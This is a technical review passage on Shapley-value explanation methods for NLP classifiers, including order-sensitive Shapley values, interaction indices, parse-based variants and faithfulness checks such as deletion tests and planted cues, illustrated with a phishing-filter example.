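A Shapley value can only credit something that the method removes. Lu and Datta (2022) therefore made word order removable in *Order-sensitive Shapley Values for Evaluating Conceptual Soundness of NLP Models*. They treat a text of n words as a game with 2n players. Each word has an occurrence feature for whether it is present and an order feature for whether it is in the right place. The Shapley formula stays the same.

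The method changes how SHAP calculates the score v(S) for a set S of these features. It replaces every word whose occurrence feature is missing from S, shuffles the words whose order features are missing, and averages the classifier's scores over the replacements and shuffles. Standard SHAP is the special case in which the order features are always present, so their values are zero and the other values are ordinary Shapley values.

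Lu and Datta shuffle words in two ways. In absolute shuffling, words that keep their order features stay in place while the others trade places. In relative shuffling, the words that keep their order features may move along the text together, as long as the spacing between them stays the same. For example, if only a and b keep their order features in the sequence a, b, c, d, absolute shuffling allows abcd and abdc, while relative shuffling also allows arrangements such as cabd and cdab. A classifier that relies on a word's exact position will respond differently to the two shuffles than one that relies only on relative order.

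The method distinguishes the two filters for "verify account" that SHAP can't. For the filter that scores "account verify" at 0.90, the order features get zero and the words keep their values of 0.45 and 0.35. For the filter that scores it at 0.40, the two order features together get 0.04 with absolute positions or 0.125 with relative order, and the words' combined value falls by the same amount.

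Two things keep these order values small, even though the filter's score falls by 0.50 when the words change places. First, a random shuffle of two words restores the original order half the time, so the score without order features is the average of 0.90 and 0.40, which is 0.65. This matters less in longer texts, where a shuffle seldom restores the order. Second, whatever the text's length, order affects this filter only when both words are visible, so SHAP splits the credit between the order features and the words. An order value above zero shows that order matters, but not how much reordering would lower the score.

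Lu and Datta first tried the method on artificial data for which they knew the right explanation. They trained small networks to classify sequences of eight symbols on three tasks: whether the sequence begins with a repeated symbol, whether it has two identical symbols side by side, and whether it has any repeated symbol. The sequence 1 1 2 3 4 5 6 7 is a positive example in all three tasks, but its order matters only in the first two. Ordinary Shapley values were the same for all three models, crediting the first two symbols. The order-sensitive values also credited the order of those symbols in the first two tasks but not in the third. For the transformer models, the order-sensitive values' correlation with the correct explanation was 0.96 for absolute positions and 0.89 for relative order. Ordinary Shapley values, with the credit for order set to zero, reached 0.76. Methods that use the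 network's gradients to credit its position vectors reached at most 0.40.

Lu and Datta then turned to HANS, a challenge set for classifiers that judge whether one sentence follows from another. In many of its pairs, the two sentences share their words but differ in structure, such as "The doctors visited the lawyers" and "The lawyers visited the doctors". They compared a BERT model fine-tuned on MNLI with two models designed to handle such pairs better. One was trained on extra examples that paired a sentence with its own inversion. The other was trained further on examples that a model that ignores word order could not learn. The table gives the summed values for templates where the second sentence does not follow from the first. Positive values push the model towards the wrong answer, that the second sentence does follow.

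| Model | Occurrence features | Order features | Accuracy on HANS | Accuracy when the second sentence repeats the first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original BERT | +1.01 | −0.60 | 58% | 100% |
| Extra inverted sentences | +0.36 | −0.58 | 67% | 64% |
| Further training on hard examples | +0.37 | −0.69 | 72% | 94% |

The model trained with extra inverted sentences is more accurate on HANS than the original, but its order values have hardly changed. It seems to have learned to discount shared words in general. Lu and Datta checked this by giving the models pairs in which the second sentence was an exact copy of the first, so it obviously followed. The model trained with inverted sentences got only 64% right. Ordinary Shapley values would not have revealed the problem, because they gave the same explanation for both improved models on the template with swapped nouns.

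Lu and Datta conclude that the original BERT uses only which words occur, not their order. Their figures support the weaker conclusion that the shared words outweigh the order features, which still push towards the right answer with a non-negligible combined value of −0.60. The case for the model trained on hard examples is also less clear than the table suggests, because on templates where the second sentence does follow, training with inverted sentences changed the order values more, by 0.28 against 0.15.

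Word order helps determine what the sentences in this task mean, so a high value for word order is not evidence that a classifier puts syntax before meaning. A low value is easier to interpret, as with the shuffled sentences of Pham and colleagues.

Their experiments on negation show why a function word is a poor proxy for syntax. They gave four sentiment classifiers template sentences such as "The movie is not good" and "The movie is not bad". In "not bad", the order features of both words had high values in all four models. In "not good", the values were smaller, and negligible for BERT and its compressed version, DistilBERT. The models probably treat "not" as a negative word in its own right. That is enough to classify "not good" correctly, but for "not bad" a model has to account for "not" reversing "bad".

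If BERT and DistilBERT treat "not" beside a positive adjective as negating it, they should make mistakes when it doesn't. Lu and Datta tested this by adding harmless phrases, as in "The movie is good not gonna lie". On positive sentences, the accuracy of both models fell to 85%, while two related models, RoBERTa and StructBERT, stayed at 100%. Putting a comma before the added phrase raised BERT's accuracy to 99% and DistilBERT's to 96%, and moving the phrase to the start of the sentence raised them to 100% and 99%. The mistakes therefore depended on "not" being right beside the adjective, not just on its presence in the sentence. For these models, it would be wrong to attribute the effect of "not" entirely to syntax or entirely to meaning.

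Lu and Datta measured whether pretrained language models preferred "are" to "is" in sentences such as "the surgeons that the chef owes ___ short". The word "that" had a substantial value as an order feature but not as an occurrence feature, which fits its role in marking where a clause begins. Because SHAP masks words, it would make "that" look unimportant.

The same experiment shows that an order value need not reflect syntax. For sentences like "the surgeons that owe the chef ___ short", the subject's order value was noticeably higher with absolute positions than with relative order, which suggests that the models relied partly on the subject being near the start of the text. Lu and Datta then put a single punctuation mark or symbol in front of each sentence, which shifts the subject without changing the grammar. Accuracy dropped by 4 to 14 points, depending on the model, but by at most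 5 points on sentences like the one about the chef owing the surgeons, where the two values had been close. Testers who find a high order value should therefore compute it both ways before attributing it to syntax.

The method also takes more computation. On the eight-symbol sequences it needed 2,300 to 2,500 evaluations per example, compared with about 330 for ordinary Shapley values. An email of 200 tokens would have 400 players. The method covers only part of syntactic form, because shuffling words doesn't change their endings or parts of speech.

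### Interactions and syntactic distance

Instead of removing order, a tester can look at which pairs of words have joint effects. If a model combines words along grammatical lines, a verb and its object should interact more than two words that happen to be equally far apart in the text. Singhvi, Misra and colleagues (2025), in *Using Shapley interactions to understand how models use structure*, tested this on two language models. They measured the interaction between tokens A and B as

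STII(A, B) = ‖ φ(∅) − φ(A) − φ(B) + φ(A, B) ‖ / ‖ φ(∅) ‖

STII stands for Shapley Taylor interaction index. Here φ(∅) is the result with neither token removed, φ(A) and φ(B) are the results with only A or only B removed, and φ(A, B) is the result with both removed. The calculation averages over sampled combinations of the other tokens. A language model gives a list of outputs, one for each word it might predict, so the bars denote the length of a vector. Dividing by the length of φ(∅) puts different texts on a common scale.

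For "verify account" there are no other tokens to average over and only one output. The numerator is 0.90 − 0.20 − 0.30 + 0.10 = 0.50, the same interaction as before, and dividing by 0.90 gives an index of 0.56. The index would be the same whether "account verify" scored 0.90 or 0.40, so we can learn no more about word order from a single interaction than from the SHAP values. The index also doesn't show whether the combination raises or lowers the score, because a length has no sign. Evidence about syntax has to come from the pattern across many pairs.

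Singhvi and colleagues took English text from Wikipedia, cut each input to 20 tokens, and used the spaCy parser to link each word to the word it depends on. The syntactic distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them. In "We suspended your old account", "suspended" and "account" are three positions apart but only one link apart.

Words that are close in the grammar also tend to be close in the text, and nearby tokens interact more regardless of grammar. To separate the effects of syntax and position, Singhvi and colleagues grouped word pairs by the number of positions between the two words and by the pair's distance from the word the model was predicting. Within each group, they calculated the correlation between syntactic distance and interaction. A negative correlation means that grammatically closer words interact more.

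For GPT-2, which predicts each token from the ones before it, every statistically significant correlation was negative, ranging from −0.09 to −0.05. For BERT, which predicts hidden tokens from the words on both sides, some were negative and some positive, ranging from −0.09 to 0.04. The paper describes the GPT-2 correlation as strong, but it is consistent rather than strong, since a rank correlation of −0.09 accounts for less than 1% of the variation in the ranks. Syntactic distance appears to be weakly related to how much a pair interacts in GPT-2, but other factors account for most of the differences between pairs.

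The finding about which kind of model follows syntax has also changed direction. An earlier version, *Knowing Your Nonlinearities* (Singhvi, Erkelens and colleagues, 2024), reported that all the significant correlations were negative in both models and stronger in BERT. It concluded that masked models like BERT rely more on syntax in their interactions than models like GPT-2 do. The abstract of *Shapley Interactions for Complex Feature Attribution*, from an even earlier stage of the work, also credited the syntactic effect to masked models. The 2024 version cut its texts to 50 tokens and the 2025 version used 20, but it isn't clear whether this caused the reversal. The correlations are so small that a modest change in method could plausibly change their sign. Anyone who cites this work as evidence about BERT should state which version they mean.

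Meaning produces interactions too. Singhvi and colleagues found that in both models, tokens interact more if they belong to the same fixed expression. The effect was stronger for idioms such as "close call", whose words do not have their usual senses, than for literal expressions such as "near miss". So a tester can't treat the sum of all the interactions in an email as a measure of syntax. The joint effect of "verify" and "account" could come partly from the grammatical link between them, partly from the meaning of the phrase, and partly from how often the two words appear together in phishing emails.

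Some evidence suggests that interactions can reveal grammar when a model is known to have learned it. *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models* (2023) describes models trained to perfection on an artificial classification task based on a known formal grammar. Some interaction methods recovered the grammar's rules, but only in specific configurations. With real classifiers, the learned rules aren't known in advance, so a tester who finds no grammatical pattern in the interactions can't tell whether the classifier ignores grammar or the method missed it.

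A tester could adapt the design to a phishing filter by replacing the predicted word with the phishing score. Because the filter gives one score for the whole email, the tester wouldn't need to control for distance to a predicted word, but would still have to compare word pairs that are the same distance apart. Excluding idioms and common phrases would also help. Even a clear correlation would show only that syntactically close words tend to have joint effects on the score, not that those effects are larger than the effects of single words, which is what the weight claim is about.

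### Ranking hand-built grammatical features

Another approach is to give the classifier grammatical features instead of the words themselves. *Classifying Dominant Temporal Orientation without Pretrained Text Embeddings* does this to classify sentences as mainly about the past, the present or the future. It reduces each sentence to 101 counts: 49 for parts of speech, 45 for grammatical relations and 7 for ways of referring to the future. The classifier, XGBoost, combines many small decision trees. It labelled 92% of the test sentences correctly.

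In the SHAP ranking, modal verbs such as "will" and "might" come third at 0.50, after the past-tense tag (1.66) and base-form verbs. Since each feature is a grammatical count, its SHAP value does not need to be divided between grammar and meaning. To check that the ranking was useful, the study retrained the classifier on only the top features, adding more in order of their SHAP values. Accuracy rose until about 40 features and then levelled off.

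Because the ranking includes no semantic features, the past-tense tag would probably rank first whether word meanings were useless for this task or far more informative than grammar. Tense also carries meaning here. English uses it to express when something happens, which is what the label is about, so a classifier that relies on tense is mostly using grammar to get at meaning. Tense doesn't always match the time described, though. In "We had better buy a car", an example from the study, "had" carries the past-tense tag but the sentence is about the future.

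The texts also favour grammar. About 80% of the 1,799 sentences come from State of the Union addresses, and about 19% come from templates that the researchers wrote after noticing that the classifier made regular errors. The template for the future is "I { } go to Paris { }", with fillers such as "will" and "might" in the first gap and "next week" and "later" in the second. Such sentences tie the label closely to particular verb forms.

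The study does include a partial contest. It also trained XGBoost on sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a pretrained model produces to represent a whole sentence. In cross-validation, the grammatical counts reached 91.1%. Embeddings from Google's Universal Sentence Encoder were about 10 points worse on their own, and the two together reached 93.1%. We can treat the two sets of features as players in a game whose payoff is accuracy. Always guessing "past", the most common label, would be right about 36% of the time. With the other figures rounded to 91%, 81% and 93%, the Shapley values in percentage points are

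counts: ½ × [(91 − 36) + (93 − 81)] = 33.5

embeddings: ½ × [(81 − 36) + (93 − 91)] = 23.5

This comparison at least includes features for both grammar and meaning, and the grammatical counts receive more of the attribution. But the embeddings represent grammar as well as meaning, so the comparison doesn't cleanly separate the two. The study also tried BERT-based embeddings, which did slightly worse than Google's, but it didn't fine-tune them. The result indicates which features help XGBoost on this task. A transformer trained on the same sentences might use quite different information.

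A tester could try to close that gap by training XGBoost to imitate a transformer filter's scores from grammatical counts and word meanings, then ranking these inputs with SHAP. But correlations between the inputs can make the ranking misleading. If phishing emails use many imperatives and the filter reacts only to "verify" and "click", the count of imperatives will still help predict the filter's scores, so SHAP will credit the count even though the filter never used it.

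### Explanations arranged by a parse

GrammarSHAP and SyntaxShap use a parse to decide which words to mask together when calculating attributions. Despite the methods' names, their output does not measure how much a classifier relies on syntax.

*GrammarSHAP* (Mosca, Demirtürk and colleagues, 2022) uses a parser to divide a sentence into nested phrases. At the lowest level every word is a separate feature, further up the features are phrases such as "the storytelling", and at the top the whole sentence is one feature. At each level the method masks all the words of a phrase together and runs a version of Kernel SHAP on the phrases, so readers can view explanations at different levels of detail.

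Mosca and colleagues tested GrammarSHAP on DistilBERT classifiers for film reviews. An explanation took an average of 183 seconds on a laptop, compared with 2 seconds for Partition SHAP and 3,554 seconds for Kernel SHAP on single words with the values added up afterwards. They judged the quality of the explanations by looking at examples. In a review with both praise and complaint, GrammarSHAP picked out phrases of both kinds, while the version based on single words showed only those that agreed with the overall verdict. They acknowledge that the method still needs a quantitative evaluation.

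Phrases are often a sensible unit for a reader, but they come from the parser, and GrammarSHAP would produce them for any classifier. For example, a filter might give each word a fixed number of points and add them up, ignoring word order and grammar. GrammarSHAP would still divide that filter's score among noun phrases and verb phrases, and each phrase would get the sum of its words' points.

SyntaxShap goes further and changes the values. Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady (2024), in *SYNTAXSHAP*, designed it for language models that predict the next word. It uses a dependency tree, which has the main verb at the top, the words that depend on the verb one level down, and so on. When the method reaches a word at some level, it adds the word only to combinations that the tree allows. A combination may include some of the words at one level only if it includes every word at the levels above,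 and it may not reach below the level of the word in question. The value of word i is the plain average of its contributions:

φ_i = (1 / N_i) × Σ [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

The sum runs over the allowed combinations S without word i, N_i is the number of these combinations, and f is the probability the model gives the word it predicted. A weighted variant divides the value by the word's level in the tree, on the assumption that words near the top are more important.

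For example, in "verify account", "verify" is at the top of the tree, so it can join only the empty combination, and its value is 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20. "Account" is one level down and can join either the empty combination or "verify", so its value is the average of 0.10 and 0.60, which is 0.35.

| Method | "verify" | "account" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Shapley values | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.80 |
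| SyntaxShap | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| Weighted SyntaxShap | 0.20 | 0.175 | 0.375 |

The ranking of the two words changes between rows, though the filter and its four scores stay the same. "Verify" loses more than half its value because it can't be combined with "account" under the tree's structure, and it ranks first again in the last row because the weights are higher near the top of the tree. All three rows would be identical for a filter that scored "account verify" at 0.90 and so ignored word order. The values also no longer add up to the 0.80 rise in the score. Amara and colleagues acknowledge that the method gives up this property, called efficiency, and argue that Shapley's axioms aren't always suited to selecting important features.

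The SyntaxShap paper tests its method by keeping only the top-ranked half of the words in each input and measuring how much the probabilities of the model's ten most likely next words change. With Mistral 7B, keeping the words SyntaxShap chose changed the predictions less than keeping those chosen by rival methods on all three datasets. With GPT-2, the simpler technique of removing one word at a time did better, scoring 0.26 against SyntaxShap's 0.35 on a set of general factual statements (lower is better). SyntaxShap's advantage therefore depends on the model. Even the Mistral results show only that a parse tree can help find words that matter for a prediction, and those words may matter because of their meaning. Any mistakes the parser makes also carry over into SyntaxShap's results, which is a concern for phishing emails with broken grammar.

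A parse can still help to measure reliance on syntax if the tester compares it with another way of grouping the words. For example, the tester could calculate the interactions within the parser's phrases, then within groups of neighbouring words that have the same lengths but cut across phrase boundaries. A filter that just adds up points for words would show no interaction in either set. If the interactions are clearly stronger within the real phrases, and remain so after the tester excludes idioms and stock expressions, the filter is probably responding to something that follows the grammar of the sentence.

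## Checking that the attribution describes the classifier

SHAP, order-sensitive Shapley values and interaction scores all return numbers for any classifier and any text, so getting an attribution is not evidence that it is correct. An attribution is faithful to the degree that it describes what the classifier computes, and plausible to the degree that readers find it convincing. Suppose a phishing filter blocks an email because of its greeting, but the explanation highlights "verify" and "password". Most readers would find that explanation plausible, even though it is unfaithful.

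Plausibility is an especially poor guide in a test of syntax, because people expect nouns and verbs to matter. If a filter does respond to "has been" and "which", a faithful explanation will highlight those words, and a reader may dismiss them as noise. Whether highlights help a reader is a separate question. In a study by Zafar and colleagues, people labelling film reviews as positive or negative were right 87% of the time without highlights and 80% with the highest-ranked tokens highlighted. The highlights seem to have distracted people, but may still have been faithful to the classifier.

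### Deletion tests

If an attribution ranks the right words first, masking those words should lower the score, and keeping only those words should preserve it. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, use two standard measures of this:

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x with the top-ranked tokens masked)

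sufficiency = f(x) − f(x with all the other tokens masked)

Here f is the score for the label the classifier chose. A faithful ranking should have high comprehensiveness and, despite the name, low sufficiency. Hase and colleagues average each measure over several cut-offs, masking or keeping 5% to 50% of the tokens.

For "verify account", SHAP ranks "verify" first. Masking it gives a comprehensiveness of 0.90 − 0.20 = 0.70, and keeping it alone gives a sufficiency of 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60. Ranking "account" first would give a comprehensiveness of 0.60 and a sufficiency of 0.70, which is worse on both measures because higher comprehensiveness and lower sufficiency are better.

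*Cross-Domain Faithfulness Evaluation of SHAP and Attention-Based Explanations in Transformer NLP Models* (Firmawan and Darnoto, 2026) uses a deletion test on four transformers to compare SHAP with attention weights, which measure how much of each token's information the network mixes into the others. On film reviews, masking the five tokens that SHAP ranked highest changed BERT's confidence by an average of 42.7 percentage points, compared with 28.4 for the five tokens with the most attention. SHAP did better than attention for every model, on both film reviews and hate speech.

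That result is weaker evidence for SHAP than it seems. The test masks tokens and records how the score changes, which is also how SHAP computes its values, so the test suits SHAP particularly well. The comparison also lacks a random ranking and uses one training run per model. It counts absolute changes, so a token whose removal makes the classifier more confident counts in the method's favour as much as one whose removal makes it less confident.

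Baselines matter because a method can score well on these measures without explaining much. Hase and colleagues compared LIME with a random search, which draws many random sets of tokens, scores each set and keeps the best. LIME is an older method that, like Kernel SHAP, masks random sets of tokens and fits a linear equation to the scores. It was the best of the ranking methods they tested (SHAP was not among them), yet random search beat it on sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons. On one dataset, the classifier was on average slightly more confident about the fragments that random search found than about the full texts. A classifier can be confident about a fragment for reasons that didn't affect its prediction for the whole text.

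An attribution can also fail to describe the classifier. In Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde (2026), *Behind the [MASK]*, a BERT model predicts dementia from transcripts of people describing a picture, by filling in the last word of a sentence about the patient's diagnosis. It was right about 83% of the time on 48 test transcripts. Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde ranked the tokens with integrated gradients, a method that adds up the slope of the score as the input changes gradually from a blank baseline to the real text. Masking the top 5% of the tokens ranked as supporting a dementia prediction lowered its probability by only 0.008, and masking the top half raised it by 0.032.

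They also ran an insertion test, which restores the top-ranked tokens to a masked transcript and should raise the probability. Restoring the top half lowered it by 0.092. For an ordinary BERT classifier trained on the same transcripts, the same step raised it by 0.122, so the fault lies in the combination of this model and this method. (As the paper defines the test, it starts from a transcript with only the top-ranked tokens masked. Insertion would then simply undo deletion, and the two figures would match. They don't, so the test presumably started from a more heavily masked transcript.)

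Passing deletion and insertion tests shows that the top-ranked words influence the score, but not whether they do so through their grammar or their meaning. The filter that scores "account verify" at 0.90 and the filter that scores it at 0.40 have the same comprehensiveness and sufficiency on "verify account", because masking never changes the word order.

### Repetition with other masks, seeds and models

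Repeating SHAP with new random seeds shows its sampling error but not the effect of the masking method. To measure that effect, a tester could compute the function words' share of the attribution twice, first replacing hidden words with mask tokens and then switching off attention to them instead. If the share is 44% with one method and 20% with the other, it reflects the masking method as much as the classifier.

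Such differences are a realistic worry. Hase and colleagues removed the same randomly chosen words from texts in five ways and measured the classifiers' accuracy. On sentences from film reviews, BERT's accuracy was up to 10.45 points lower when zero vectors replaced the removed words than when mask tokens did. Both methods removed the same words, so the whole difference came from the substitute.

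The tester can also retrain the classifier from different random starting weights and explain both copies. Zafar and colleagues did this and compared the top quarter of features in each copy's ranking:

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

A and B are the two sets of top features. If each set has five tokens and three are in both, J is 3/7, or 0.43. For BERT classifiers of film reviews, the two sets of tokens never matched exactly, while the sets of sentences matched in 53% of reviews. Part of that difference arises because small sets can match exactly far more easily than large ones. The top quarter of a 12-sentence review is three sentences, while the top quarter of 200 tokens is 50 tokens. Sentences were more consistent in eight of the twelve combinations of model and dataset, but on Wikipedia articles, tokens were more consistent for all four models.

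When two copies get different explanations, the attribution may be unreliable, or the copies may have learned different things, as BERT and RoBERTa did in the tests by Ravuru and Srivastava. Agreement on ordinary emails doesn't show that the copies learned the same things, because SHAP relies mostly on their scores for masked emails, which may differ. Such differences matter little to someone investigating a single deployed filter, but a general claim about transformer classifiers should hold for whichever copy training produces, so it needs attributions from several copies.

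A different kind of check is to erase what the classifier learned and see whether the explanation changes. If it stays the same, it was not describing what the classifier learned. Zafar and colleagues compared each trained classifier with a copy in which they had randomised every layer outside the encoder. Because the copy keeps the encoder, which is most of the transformer, some overlap between the two models' explanations is legitimate. For BERT on film reviews, the two models' top quarters of sentences had no overlap in 49% of reviews, while their top quarters of tokens had none in only 8%.

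Zafar and colleagues treat this as evidence that sentence explanations are more robust, but chance produces a similar contrast. Two random sets of three sentences out of 12 share none 38% of the time, while two random sets of 50 tokens out of 200 share about a dozen on average and almost always share at least one. A tester should therefore report both the observed overlap and the overlap expected by chance.

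### Comparison with other attribution methods

In one example, *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) applies four attribution methods to a BERT model's prediction for a film-review sentence containing the word "eastwood". One method gives the name the highest value in the sentence, two give it the lowest, and the fourth gives it a value in between. A developer who suspected that the model associates certain names with a label could find evidence for or against this, depending on the method.

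To compare two methods over many texts, a tester can count how often they give a token the same sign and measure how similarly they rank the tokens. The usual measure for rankings is Spearman's correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d_i² / [n(n² − 1)]

Here n is the number of tokens and d_i is the difference between token i's two ranks. Identical rankings give 1, and unrelated rankings give about 0.

Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde compared Partition SHAP with integrated gradients on their dementia model. Both methods gave high values to the same kinds of token, namely words for things in the picture, conversational words such as "well", and fragments left by the tokeniser. They agreed much less on individual tokens. Of the 20 tokens with the strongest positive or negative averages under integrated gradients, 11 had the same sign under SHAP, when about ten would match by chance. The rank correlation was 0.362.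 The word "cookies" pushed towards dementia under integrated gradients and away from it under SHAP.

Some of this disagreement may come from how the methods were run. The integrated gradients averages cover five training runs, whereas the SHAP values cover one. SHAP was also limited to 500 evaluations per transcript, and a balanced hierarchy needs 684 to divide a text of just 32 tokens into single tokens. The transcripts are almost certainly longer than 32 tokens, since the word "and" occurs five times in each on average. Many of the SHAP values must therefore be shares of the credit assigned to a group of tokens. With a higher limit, the two methods might agree better.

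The SHAP averages also don't consistently support the idea that the model responds to inflection. "Dry" and "reach" have positive averages, while "drying" and "reaching" have negative ones, which could suggest that the model treats "-ing" forms as a sign of health. But the fragment "ing", when it is a token of its own, has one of the highest positive averages. Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde warn against treating the direction of individual tokens as stable linguistic evidence. Conclusions about kinds of cue seem safer, although the agreement on kinds is a judgement from reading the lists, not a measurement.

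Agreement between methods can mislead too. In *Ben-Misandry*, Nipu, Mitra and colleagues (2026) trained transformers to sort 5,000 Bengali comments, all written by GPT-4.1, into five kinds of hostility towards men and one neutral class. Their best system, which averages the outputs of two transformers, labelled 96.6% of the test comments correctly. In a comment from the class for female-supremacist framing and derailing, SHAP gave the highest value to "kastodi" (custody), and LIME picked out the same top tokens. "Kastodi" also had the highest log-odds ratio for that class, a statistic that compares a word's frequency in one class with its frequency in the others.

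All three results may well identify the cue correctly, but they come from the same synthetic comments. GPT-4.1 may tend to mention custody when generating comments for that class, and a classifier that had learned only this pattern would produce the same agreement. Nipu and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the match as internal consistency, not proof that the model understands misandry.

The concern is more serious because a linear classifier in the same study reached 91.8% accuracy by counting fragments of three to five characters, with no access to sentence structure. Evidently, a classifier can sort most of these comments without using syntax or sentence meaning. Reliance on a lexical cue would produce a high value for "kastodi", so a high value isn't evidence that meaning outweighs syntax, even though the word is a noun with a clear meaning.

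### Planted cues

Deletion, repetition and comparison all lack a known right answer. A tester can create one by training a classifier to use a planted cue as a shortcut, then checking whether the attribution method finds it. Bastings and colleagues developed this protocol for text classifiers, including BERT. Sippy and colleagues had planted single words in 2020, but only for a simpler kind of network.

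The tester copies random texts from a real dataset, inserts made-up tokens that occur nowhere else, and labels each copy according to the shortcut. One model trains on the original data and another on the same data plus the copies, which make the training set 20% larger. Both then label a test set in which only the planted tokens predict the label. In Bastings and colleagues' experiments, the models trained with the copies got at least 99.7% right, so they must have used the planted tokens. The others got 50%, which is chance. On ordinary texts, the models trained with the copies were at most 0.6 points less accurate on average, so they remained realistic classifiers.

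With the right answer known, the tester counts how many of the planted tokens reach the top of the ranking:

precision@k = (1/|D|) Σ |top_k(x) ∩ planted(x)| / k

The sum runs over every text x in the test set D, and k is the number of planted tokens per text. A second measure, mean rank, is how far down the ranking one must go, on average, to find all k planted tokens. It reveals cases where a method ranks one token of a pair first and the other far down.

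Bastings and colleagues planted three types of cue. With a single token, that token determines the label by itself. With a token in context, the token determines the label only if a second token is also present. With an ordered pair, the label depends on which of two tokens comes first. For the two-token cues, they also inserted one token without the other into ordinary texts and left the labels unchanged, so that neither token was informative alone. The table gives the range of precision for BERT over three datasets.

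| Method | Single token | Token in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the gradient at each token | 0.99 | 0.87–0.99 | 0.96–1.00 |
| LIME, unknown-word token as mask | 0.98–1.00 | 0.59–0.88 | 0.71–0.78 |
| Integrated gradients, mask-token baseline | 0.69–0.99 | 0.50–0.62 | 0.47–0.71 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.29–0.59 | 0.35–0.58 | 0.31–0.50 |

The tests did not include SHAP. The most similar method in the table is LIME, and its results suggest that a method that succeeds with a single word may still fail with combinations. On short film-review sentences, LIME's precision for a token in context also fell from 0.88 to 0.62 when the mask token replaced the unknown-word token. Bastings and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning exposes a model to the unknown-word token but not to the mask token. This is a concern for SHAP, whose software uses the mask token by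 default. Exact Shapley values would split the joint effect of two planted tokens equally, so both should rank near the top. The tester would have to check whether an estimate based on a few thousand masked versions of a long email does as well.

A method can score a precision of 1.00 on the ordered pair without showing that order decides the label, because the correct answer is the same two highlighted tokens whichever comes first. Bastings and colleagues used only lexical cues partly because they doubted that a person could recognise even a simple grammatical rule from a dozen highlighted words.

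To plant a syntactic cue, the tester would need examples in which no single word predicts the label. For example, the tester could label "Today we suspended your account" as phishing and "We suspended your account today" as honest, which contain the same words, and do the same with many other adverbs and messages. The tester would then try the classifier on adverbs and verbs that never appeared in the planted training examples, to verify that it had learned the construction and not a list of openings.

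Precision@k does not apply here, because no set of tokens is the right answer. SHAP would probably give "today" a large positive value at the start of the sentence and a negative value at the end. Averaging the absolute values would make the word look like a strong lexical cue, while averaging the signed values would make it look irrelevant. The tester would find the rule only by comparing the same word in both positions. Even that comparison could fail with mask tokens, because the filter can still detect a token before "we", so masking "today" might barely change the score.

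The tester therefore needs another criterion for success, which could be whether the analysis can distinguish the classifier from a second one trained with a planted word. Order-sensitive Shapley values should give substantial credit to order in the first classifier and almost none in the second. Lu and Datta's experiments with eight-symbol sequences followed this logic. Real sentences are harder to use because many constructions add words of their own, as the passive adds "was" and often "by". The classifier could learn those words and ignore the construction unless the training data also included active sentences that contain them, such as "The driver was late by an hour".

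### Theoretical objections and replies

An attribution that passes these checks still depends on the classifier's scores for masked texts, which may be unlike any text in its training data. Hase and colleagues illustrate the problem with a BERT model trained to label single words as positive or negative. If the mask token replaces the word, every explanation compares the word's score with the score for a lone mask token. The model was never trained to score a lone mask token, so that score depends largely on arbitrary factors like the random starting weights. The attribution partly reflects these factors, even though people take it to describe what the model learned from data.

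Their remedy is to add masked copies of the texts to each training batch, with between 50% and 95% of the tokens removed and the labels unchanged. Over six datasets, this lowered accuracy on normal texts by 0.7 points on average and improved accuracy on masked texts by up to 22.9 points. It also made the deletion tests harder to do well on. With random search, comprehensiveness fell by up to 24 points, which suggests that some of the high scores for ordinary classifiers came from odd outputs on masked texts.

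The remedy works well for developers who will deploy the retrained filter, but less well for testing an existing one, because the retrained filter is a different classifier. Retraining could also change the property under test. A filter trained on thousands of texts with most of their words missing learns that broken grammar does little to predict the label, and may come to rely less on syntax. A tester who retrains a filter this way should compare both versions on intact emails before applying the results of one to the other.

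In *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* (2024), Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues object to additive explanations. They prove that the usual transformer design cannot represent an additive model, in which each token contributes a fixed amount, because attention weights must sum to one, so each token's share shrinks as others are added.

A much simplified filter shows why this matters for function words. Suppose the filter averages the evidence from all visible words, with equal attention to each, and scores an empty text 0. "Verify" carries evidence of 2 and "the" carries 0. The filter scores "verify" alone at 2, "the" alone at 0, and both together at 1. The Shapley values are 1.5 for "verify" and −0.5 for "the". "The" provides no evidence about the label, and its value is negative only because it takes attention away from "verify". A tester who found such values for articles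 throughout a dataset might conclude that the filter uses grammar.

The Shapley formula averages the effects of adding each word, without assuming that the classifier is additive. Adding "the" after "verify" really does lower this filter's score, so the objection applies to interpreting the values as fixed amounts of evidence. Leemann and colleagues propose instead giving every token two numbers, one for its evidence and one for how much attention it attracts. In the example, this would distinguish a word that provides no evidence from one that provides evidence against phishing.

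Huang and Marques-Silva dispute whether Shapley values measure importance. In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), they call a feature relevant if it belongs to some minimal set of features whose values guarantee the prediction, whatever values the other features take. They construct classifiers for which irrelevant features have non-zero Shapley values and relevant ones have Shapley values of zero.

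A simple filter reproduces the first kind of conflict. Suppose it blocks every email that contains "verify" and every email that lacks "invoice". It blocks the text "verify invoice" because of "verify", and would do so with or without "invoice". With 1 for blocked and 0 for delivered, and deletion as the mask, the Shapley values are 0.50 for "verify" and −0.50 for "invoice". The two words appear equally influential, although only "verify" affects the decision on this email.

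A defender can reply that the two definitions measure different things. The −0.50 correctly reflects that "invoice" would matter if "verify" were hidden. But the critics' definition is more relevant to the weight claim, since decision weight concerns how much the output changes when something in the actual email changes. The dispute may also have a technical solution. In 2025, Huang, Marques-Silva and Létoffé proposed keeping the Shapley formula but changing its input scores v(S) so that irrelevant features receive no credit.

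*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) raises the broadest objection. Its theorems cover methods such as SHAP and integrated gradients, whose attributions add up to the whole change in the score and whose attributions for a sum of models are the sum of those for each model. The theorems assume a class of models flexible enough to include typical neural networks, and a user who knows the attribution but cannot otherwise examine the model. Under these assumptions, an attribution can be no better than random guessing for answering questions such as whether a small change to a feature would raise or lower the output.

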